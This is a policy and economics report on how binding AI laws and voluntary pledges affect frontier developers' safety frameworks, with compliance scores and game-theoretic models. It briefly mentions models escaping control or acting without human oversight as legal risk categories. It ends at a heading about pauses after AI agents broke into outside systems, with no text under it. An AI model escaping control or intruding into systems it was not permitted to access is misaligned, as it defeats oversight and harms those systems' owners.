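# How binding rules and voluntary commitments affect AI developers' safety practices

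## What counts as binding and what counts as voluntary

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence take on safety duties through voluntary commitments and binding obligations. Voluntary commitments are public promises that no law required and that a company can withdraw without legal penalty. Binding obligations are duties that a law or treaty sets, and breaching them has legal consequences. Between 2023 and 2026, much the same group of companies took on both. They made pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Legislation followed in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, and there was another White House pledge in September 2026. Legislators based much of the law on what the companies had already promised, so the line between the two categories is less clear than the definitions suggest.

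### Developers, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in the United States define the term more precisely, by the computing power used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

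Outsiders have trouble applying this test because developers seldom publish the figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's list relies on estimates, but the statute uses the actual figure, which the developer knows. Anthropic and Google could therefore be covered even though none of their models are on the list.

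A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve policies describe safeguards for releasing a model, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

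Nine of the twelve also contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

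In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have a specified safeguard in place if a model reaches a specified threshold. In outline, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must be in place even while the company is still developing it. Someone has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and in a purely voluntary scheme the developer makes both judgements.

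### Binding as a matter of degree

Scholars of international relations met the same difficulty with treaties, some of which bind states in law and ask almost nothing of them. Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik, Slaughter and Snidal (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed three scales in place of a yes-or-no question:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. At the bottom of the scale stands a text whose parties expressly deny that it is law.
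- **Precision** is the extent to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is the extent to which the parties have given a third party authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it, and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can each be high or low regardless of the others. Abbott and his co-authors rated the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer high on obligation and low on precision, and its 1987 Montreal Protocol high on both, with little delegation in either case. Both agreements legally bound states, but only the Protocol specified which chemicals to cut and by how much. In this vocabulary, "hard law" is high on all three scales, and "soft law" falls short on at least one.

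The White House pledges of 2023 rank near the bottom. They deliberately impose no obligation, and they are only modestly precise. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* call for internal and external red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) before major releases, but set no number of tests and no pass mark. Their scope also differs between versions. In July 2023 the pledges applied only to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* quoted them. The text in the White House archive instead compares a new model with the company's own previous best, so a company that trailed the field would have commitments only under that wording. On delegation, the companies intended their promises to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues"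 came into force, but nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened.

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that offers a powerful general-purpose model on the European market, but it states their duties in broad terms. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise, for example, to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that does not sign must still comply and demonstrate this another way. The EU also delegates more to its regulator than the American instruments do. CSIS notes that the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can itself bring a smaller model under the strictest duties.

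California's law combines binding and voluntary elements. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. However, the developer mostly chooses what the framework requires. This is enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own safety rules and the state enforces them. A developer can therefore limit its obligations by promising less in its framework. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

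The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, with slight changes to how developers must describe their practices and who oversees them. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each required topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, paid for by developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue developers that break the law.

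A rule can be binding without being deep, where depth is how far it requires those it covers to depart from what they would have done anyway. The California Legislature found, in the preamble to SB 53, that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. An earlier and much more demanding bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS observes the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills stalled and those close to industry practice passed. If a company already follows its framework, a law close to industry practice may change its legal exposure far more than its daily work.

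### How a promise acquires legal effect

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even without an AI statute. In the United States, this happens mainly through deception law, contract and negligence.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in 2023 that a company that publicly made the White House pledges and then ignored them could face action by the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, which has treated other broken public promises as deceptive. To win, the FTC must show a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised biological-weapons testing for every major model, and then sold one untested, would be a plausible target. A first case usually ends in an order governing the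 company's future conduct, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5.

Deception law applies only when a company's conduct differs from its words, so it does not cover a company that announces it is dropping a promise before acting differently. Vague promises are also hard to prove false. California and New York have now written a version of the deception rule into their AI statutes. A large developer there may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

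A developer's pledge to the public is not normally a contract, because nobody gave anything in exchange for it. The pledge becomes enforceable once the developer puts it into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a government agency. For instance, a hospital group buying access to a model could require the supplier to keep its safety framework in force, and could terminate the agreement or claim damages if the supplier abandoned the framework. Ordinarily, only the parties can enforce such a term, and they can agree to waive it. A contract with a federal body can also limit a developer's duties under California's SB 53, which does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the contract.

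Negligence law applies after someone has suffered harm. The injured person has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonable developer would have, and that this failure caused the injury. A published framework is relevant to reasonable care because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger and thought a particular safeguard feasible. American courts generally let juries hear about a company's internal rules, though they do not usually treat those rules as the legal standard. Following common industry practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time.

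The state AI laws still allow such suits. The California Legislature and the New York State Senate both provided that the new duties do not limit remedies under existing law. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of the act itself, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Causation is likely to be the hard part of any suit, since a plaintiff would have to trace an attack or accident through a malicious user back to a safeguard that the developer promised but left out.

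### The main instruments and their status in December 2026

California's law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, has been in force since January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

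Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

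The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, Keith (2026) reported on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts to override the states: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework, and a proposed FTC policy statement. None of them is a statute. Another attempt, the FRONTIER Act, is a bill in Congress that would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed that more protective state laws should survive. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November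 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form any federal effort will take.

The most recent pledge is the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which six companies signed. According to the National Law Review, it creates no legal requirement.

| Instrument | Date and status | Companies covered | Main requirements | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023; meant to last until regulation replaces them | Seven at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises, including red-teaming, security for model weights and public reports on new models | No penalty in the text; possible FTC action for deception |
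| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024; voluntary | Sixteen at first, later twenty | Publish a safety framework | No penalty in the text; possible FTC action for deception |
| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Act 2024, Code 2025; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity; signing the Code is optional | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the Act, since August 2026 |
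| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation; only the Attorney General can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force from January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation; Attorney General sues |
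| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force from January 2027 | Frontier developers; audit duty above $500 million revenue | Framework and incident reports; annual independent audit from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; only the Attorney General can sue |
| White House accord | September 2026; voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No penalty and no supervising agency |

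The maximum fines differ more than the duties do. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The European maximum for the same company is at least fifteen times as high, and the ratio grows for larger companies because the European maximum rises with revenue. However, a developer could commit several violations in California at once.

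### Four outcomes

A rule may affect several kinds of behaviour in different ways, so whether binding rules work better than voluntary ones is too broad a question.

**Adopting a measure** means introducing a safeguard the developer did not have before, such as publishing a first framework or hiring an outside evaluator.

**Keeping to it** means doing what the measure requires later, when a release is due or a rival has moved ahead. Compliance is often harder to observe from outside than publication, because the relevant tests and decisions happen inside the company.

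**Recognising a new danger** can mean conceding that a model has reached a threshold already in the framework, or adding a kind of danger that the framework had left out. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation of people by AI, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks at that date did not. Environmental regimes have established terms for such steps. "Listing" is the formal decision to add a substance or issue to those a regime covers, and an "emerging issue" is a problem that the regime recognises as needing attention but does not yet control.

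A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or comply with every line of its framework because it never finds that a model has crossed a threshold. California's law, SB 53, regulates the three unevenly. A developer faces a penalty for breaking its framework and must review it every year, but has to update it only "as appropriate". The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. A developer that came to worry about mass manipulation would have no duty under the law to add it to its framework.

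**Participating** concerns which companies or states join a scheme and whether they stay in it. A company chooses whether to sign a pledge, but legislators decide which companies a statute covers by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue. Companies still have some choice under a statute because they can decide where to do business. The RAISE Act, for example, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

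## Why a developer adopts a safety measure, with and without a legal duty

A developer will adopt safety measures that pay for themselves without outside pressure. Other measures cost the company more than they bring in, even when they would greatly benefit everyone else. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s in polluting firms, which could cut emissions voluntarily or wait until a law required it. Their models apply to AI developers with some changes, since both kinds of company weigh a definite cost now against a law that may never pass.

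### The costs and gains that a developer compares

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have outside experts test each major model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. Five quantities matter:

- c, the cost of the measure, including fees, staff time and computing power
- g, the developer's own gain from it, such as fewer accidents and easier sales to cautious customers
- r, the business that the developer loses to rivals that skip the measure
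- T, the regulatory threat, which is the cost of a possible future law multiplied by how much adoption lowers the chance of that law
- P, the expected legal penalty for skipping the measure, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection

A developer that considers only its own finances adopts the measure if g + T + P is greater than c + r. It counts harm to the public only where that harm costs the company money, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

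Economists disagree about which of these terms explains most voluntary action. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) reports that some economists think firms act to please customers, employees and investors, which raises g, while others think firms act to prevent or weaken a law, which is T. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes the cost r as a prisoner's dilemma. All developers might be better off if everyone were careful, but one that takes less care than its rivals gains speed and market share.

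In an illustrative example, a safety measure costs a developer 4 and saves it 1, so the net cost is 3. The example assumes for now that the developer would lose no business to rivals by adopting the measure. Without any pressure, the developer does not adopt the measure.

Now suppose a possible law would cost the developer 8, and adopting the measure, at a cost of 3, would certainly prevent it. Adopting the measure is worthwhile if the law would otherwise have more than a 37.5 percent chance of passing. In practice, a voluntary measure seldom removes the threat completely. If it lowered the law's probability from 60 to 40 percent, the expected saving would be 1.6, less than the measure's cost, so the developer would not adopt it. For the same reason, companies have little incentive to adopt a measure voluntarily if the law is sure to pass whatever they do.

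Once a law requires the measure, the developer compares the net cost of 3 with the expected penalty. If the authorities detect one violation in five, the fine has to exceed 15 for compliance to be cheaper, because 20 percent of 15 is 3. If they detect one in ten, it has to exceed 30.

Competition changes these figures. Suppose rivals without the measure would take business worth 2 from the developer, which raises the net cost to 5. The developer will then adopt the measure only if the probability of the threatened law is above 5/8. If a law is already in force, a fine just over 15 may still be enough, because the law can make the rivals adopt the measure too, and then they take no business. If the developer expects them to evade the law, the necessary fine rises to 25.

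Actual fines are small by this standard. With California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a 20 percent chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $200,000. If the fine were the only deterrent, a developer would not follow any part of its safety framework that cost more than that. The chance of detection may be lower than 20 percent. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A violation also brings legal fees and bad publicity, so the full deterrent is larger than the fine. Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, should strengthen the deterrent by making detection more likely.

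### Agreements under the threat of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a negotiation under the threat of regulation. A regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement to cut its emissions. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory cut, with a probability that both sides know. An earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), found that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to a larger cut when a law is more likely. If the probability is high enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

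An agreement is always possible because each further cut costs more than the one before. Suppose that cutting q units of pollution costs q², and that the law would require a cut of 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the law has a 36 percent chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is 36. It will therefore accept any agreement up to 6 units, because cutting 6 units costs 36. Waiting for the law would cut pollution by 3.6 units on average, so an agreement between 3.6 and 6 units suits both sides and spares the regulator a legislative fight. If the law's chance rises to 64 percent, the firm will accept up to 8 units.

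This reasoning supports the view that voluntary pledges can have a real effect if a law is a serious prospect. It fits the 2023 White House commitments only loosely. Companies made those commitments while legislators were debating regulation, but the pledges left the amount of testing open, whereas in the model the regulator and the firm agree on a definite quantity.

The model takes the probability of a law as given, which is a weakness because companies can change it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats that probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest. A company that can lower it with little lobbying has less reason to offer anything to avoid the law. The federal proposals to override state AI laws would have a similar effect. If Congress barred states from imposing new safety duties without creating its own, the threat of legislation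 would shrink and, in this model, companies would volunteer fewer safeguards.

Voluntary action can also weaken the threat of legislation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator must spend effort to get a law passed, and it spends more when the law would achieve more. A company that makes a modest improvement early reduces what the law would add. The regulator then pushes less hard, the law becomes less likely, and the company can negotiate a weaker agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that early self-regulation makes society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can use only mandatory law. But when they let the regulator influence the law's strictness instead of its probability, early self-regulation made no difference to welfare.

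### Self-regulation that keeps a law from being proposed

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model companies that respond to the public instead of a regulator. Consumers who want a law have to bear the cost of entering politics, and companies move first. The companies can voluntarily restrain themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worth that cost. Maxwell and colleagues compare this with a business that keeps a competitor out of its market, except that here the companies succeed by making consumers better off.

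Modest voluntary measures may be enough to prevent a law. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 4 overall. If companies volunteer measures worth slightly more than 4, the law would add less than 6, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The public is no worse off than after a campaign, although it gets less than half of what the law would have provided. If campaigning costs 9, companies need to volunteer only slightly more than 1. Industries whose critics find it hard to organise can therefore avoid a law by volunteering little.

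The model gives a reason to expect voluntary measures well before any bill exists, and Maxwell and colleagues found some support for it in data on toxic chemical releases. The model assumes that the public can judge what a voluntary measure is worth. This is a strong assumption for AI, because companies do most safety testing internally. If people greatly overestimate what the measures are worth, companies can prevent a campaign for regulation by doing far less than they would otherwise need to.

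### Free-riding when the threat covers an industry

Governments usually threaten a whole industry with a law, which lets each company hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Left alone, each emits 10 units of pollution and earns a profit of 100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms at 4 per unit if they miss that target. If both firms join a voluntary scheme, each cuts its emissions to 8. If only one joins, it has to cut to 6, while the other stays at 10. Their profits are as follows:

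| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A earns 100, B earns 84 | A earns 64, B earns 64 |

If firm B joins, firm A does better by staying out. If firm B stays out, firm A would rather make the whole cut alone than pay the tax. In the stable outcome, therefore, one firm makes the whole cut and the other free-rides. They still meet the target, but at a higher total cost than if they had shared the cut equally. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that joins alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so it is also stable for neither to join.

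Dawson and Segerson extend this to many identical firms and find that a subgroup has an incentive to take part even though the others free-ride. Their model offers an explanation for why only some firms join voluntary schemes that are open to all. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, free-riding instead means that every firm does somewhat too little.

Dawson and Segerson's encouraging result depends on one firm being able to make up for another. This works for total emissions, since each ton counts the same whoever emits it, but it works less well for AI safety. If one developer tests its models twice as thoroughly, its rival's untested model is no safer, and an accident involving that model could lead to a law that binds them both. All developers may therefore have to act to avoid a law.

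In the earlier example, a developer faced a net cost of 3 for adopting the measure and a cost of 8 from the threatened law. If there are five such developers, and the law is certain to come unless all five adopt, each one's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. A developer that thinks each of the other four is 80 percent likely to adopt, independently, puts the chance that all four will at about 41 percent. Adopting then saves it an expected 3.3, barely more than the cost. At 75 percent each, the expected saving falls to about 2.5, and the developer does not adopt. If the law is only 50 percent likely to come when some developer holds out, the expected saving is just 1.6 even at 80 percent each. A threat that would easily persuade a single developer can therefore fail with five, because each doubts that the others will adopt. If the government would tolerate one developer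 not adopting, each would also prefer to be that one.

A law in force removes this problem because each developer is penalized for its own failure, whatever the others do. Negligence law can have a similar but weaker effect because, as Wildeford points out, courts often judge a company's care by what comparable companies do. As more developers adopt a safeguard, the legal risk grows for those without it.

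### Promises that only their makers have to keep

One option between a pledge without penalties and a rule for everyone is to let companies refuse to make a promise but sanction those that make one and break it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested this option in a mathematical model of an AI race.

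Two developers work through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety in each round and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. If a careless developer wins, it has some probability of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

The prize is so large that the other payments hardly matter. Two careful developers finish together and split the prize. Two careless ones also split it, s times as quickly, but keep it only if no disaster occurs. The pair therefore does better by being careless if the probability of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent when s = 1.5, as in most of the simulations. Each developer has a stronger incentive to be careless than the pair does, because a careless developer racing a careful one takes the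 whole prize. In the model, careless behaviour tends to spread until the probability of disaster reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but competition makes them careless.

Han and colleagues then let the developers agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If one developer breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside institution sanctions it by slowing it down. Openly refusing the agreement carries no sanction. To see which behaviour spreads, they simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the more successful ones.

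At low risk, developers that refused the agreement and raced ahead prevailed, which was also the best outcome for the group. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers made the agreement, kept it and punished those that broke it. At higher risk, careful developers prevailed without agreements. Han and colleagues compared this with a rule that punished every careless developer, whether or not it had promised anything. When punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher, that rule suppressed risk-taking even where the group would have gained from it, which they call over-regulation.

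In the middle range, a developer does not benefit from refusing to commit, because the committed developers are careful only towards others that commit. They race too when they face a developer that refuses, so it never gets a slow opponent. Some real safety frameworks contain a similar condition, an escape clause that lets a developer relax its promise, usually if rivals do not match it. The condition may not be essential, because Han and colleagues also report similar safety results for a version in which the committed developers stay careful regardless.

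The model is more favourable to voluntary promises than the real world is likely to be:

- The sanction has to hurt. When the developer that imposed it lost as much speed as the one that had cheated, some cheats survived.
- Developers can tell whether a rival has kept its promise, which is difficult when the relevant work is secret.
- The main version has only two developers. In earlier work with more, the range in which careful behaviour wins without any intervention disappeared as the number grew.
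- A disaster costs only the careless developer. If it also harmed the public, as an AI-assisted biological attack would, racing ahead would be best for society in far fewer cases, and some of what the model counts as over-regulation would be justified.

The developers also choose only whether to promise one fixed standard of care, whereas a real company writes its own safety framework.

### How enforcement can discourage promises

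In a second illustrative example, a developer chooses the wording of its own commitment. It is considering a promise to delay any model that fails a certain test, which would earn it goodwill worth 2. There is a 30 percent chance that a delay would come at a critical moment and lose the developer 12. It would then break the promise instead, losing 4 in reputation if the promise is voluntary, or 10 in reputation and penalties together if the law enforces it.

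| | Voluntary promise | Legally enforced promise |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of breaking it | 4 | 10 |
| Expected cost (30 percent of the line above) | 1.2 | 3 |
| Net value to the developer | 0.8 | −1 |
| Decision | Makes the promise | Leaves it out |

The developer makes the promise if it is voluntary but not if it is enforceable. In this case, enforcement deprives the public of a promise that the developer would have kept seven times out of ten. No other penalty would solve the problem, because the penalty would have to exceed 12 to make the developer keep its word at the critical moment, and the developer will not make the promise if the penalty exceeds about 6.7.

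In contract law, Goetz and Scott's *Enforcing Promises* (1980) criticised earlier scholars for asking only how legal penalties affect promises people have already made. Penalties also affect how many promises people make, and what kind. Enforcement can deter useful promises, but without it people make more promises and each is less reliable.

Unreliable promises do harm because people act on them. Goetz and Scott describe someone who has $100 to spend over two periods and would normally spend $50 in each. If this person is promised another $50 in the second period, they spend $75 in the first and plan to spend $75 in the second. If the money never comes, they have only $25 left. A legislature that postpones a safety law because companies have promised to test their models is in a similar position. If the companies stop testing, the public may be worse off than if the companies had promised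 nothing.

Enforcement also affects which companies make promises. With the figures above, a developer makes the voluntary promise if the chance of having to break it is below 50 percent, and the enforceable one only if that chance is below 20 percent. An enforceable promise is therefore better evidence that the company expects to keep it, and customers may reward it with more goodwill. If goodwill rises above 3, even the original developer makes the promise. Gamage and Kedem, who study the same question in contract law, argue that people sometimes make a promise legally binding to show that they are sincere, although they would prefer not to be bound.

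Companies can also respond by weakening the wording of their commitments. Suppose the developer could add a clause that releases it from its promise whenever a delay becomes expensive, and that this hedged promise would earn goodwill of only 0.5. While promises are voluntary, the firm version is worth more, at 0.8. Under enforcement the firm version is worth −1, so the developer publishes the hedged one. It still makes the same number of commitments, but they require less of it, which outsiders may find harder to notice than a missing commitment.

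A legal minimum changes the result because the developer can no longer avoid the loss by staying silent. Suppose the law requires every developer to make the firm promise, with an expected penalty of 4 for leaving it out. A promise that everybody has to make probably earns no goodwill, so making it brings the developer an expected loss of 3, which is still less than the penalty. If breaking the promise brings a loss of more than 12, the developer also keeps it when the critical moment comes. Its expected loss is then 3.6, still less than 4.

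California has adopted only part of this solution. It requires large developers to have a framework, but ARI points out that a developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. According to ARI, it required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act follows California's approach more closely.

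In the example, a developer that foresees trouble can also revise its framework to drop the promise in time, and so lose only the 4 in reputation. Its expected loss then returns to 1.2, which makes the promise worth making again. California's law may therefore discourage ambitious promises less than the example suggests, but it also does less to make companies keep them. A developer can further reduce its legal exposure by putting its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic has done.

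## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary pledges

AI companies have been making public safety pledges since July 2023, and outsiders have checked whether they kept some of them. The most thorough check covers the 2023 White House commitments. There is less evidence on the 2024 Seoul pledge, and some deadlines for the 2026 promises have not yet passed.

### The White House commitments of 2023

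Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text. Red-teaming, for example, has three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the risks the text lists.

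A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gathered the documents by hand and used an AI search service to look for any they had missed. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the White House text was vague.

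The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each scored 67 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The six members are the July signatories other than Inflection, which scored 37 percent. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of signing early, belonging to the Forum, and being a large developer with staff to write documentation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better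 fit for the July signatories' existing business practices.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 companies had full marks, many because they make no such models |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | Only Anthropic met all seven indicators |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google met all four indicators |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government |
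| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | No more than five or six companies scored above zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The paper gives two different averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir as zero in one place and gives it full marks in another. The highest average is for marking AI-generated content. It falls to 84 percent when only the eight companies that make audio or image models are counted, but that is still the highest for any commitment.

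A company could score zero in this study on a commitment it had kept, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing defences in detail could help a thief. Earning a point also does not prove good practice. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Because each indicator is yes-or-no, a developer that red-teams a model for a day can earn the same point as one that does so for six months.

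The scores also do not measure how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The automated search covered anything companies had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. The study also has no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign. Some of the practices predated the pledges. OpenAI had described outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it pledged to do such testing.

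In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for reporting flaws. Her results mostly agree with theirs, but she also had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

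### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because its main promise was to publish a framework document by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Of the twenty companies that eventually signed, METR counted twelve with a framework in March 2025. The original signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

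The timing suggests that the pledge had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot explain theirs. But most of the other nine frameworks appeared in February 2025, around the deadline. The remaining companies apparently felt little pressure to publish after the deadline, since METR's count was no higher that December. Later counts will be weaker evidence of voluntary publication, because California's law now requires large developers to have a framework.

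AI companies' safety frameworks scored poorly in an independent assessment. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or described a systematic search for unknown dangers.

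This standard is demanding for a young industry, and the Seoul signatories had not promised to meet it. A company could keep its promise to publish and still score 8 percent, because the pledge let companies decide most of the content.

### Pauses after AI agents broke into outside systems

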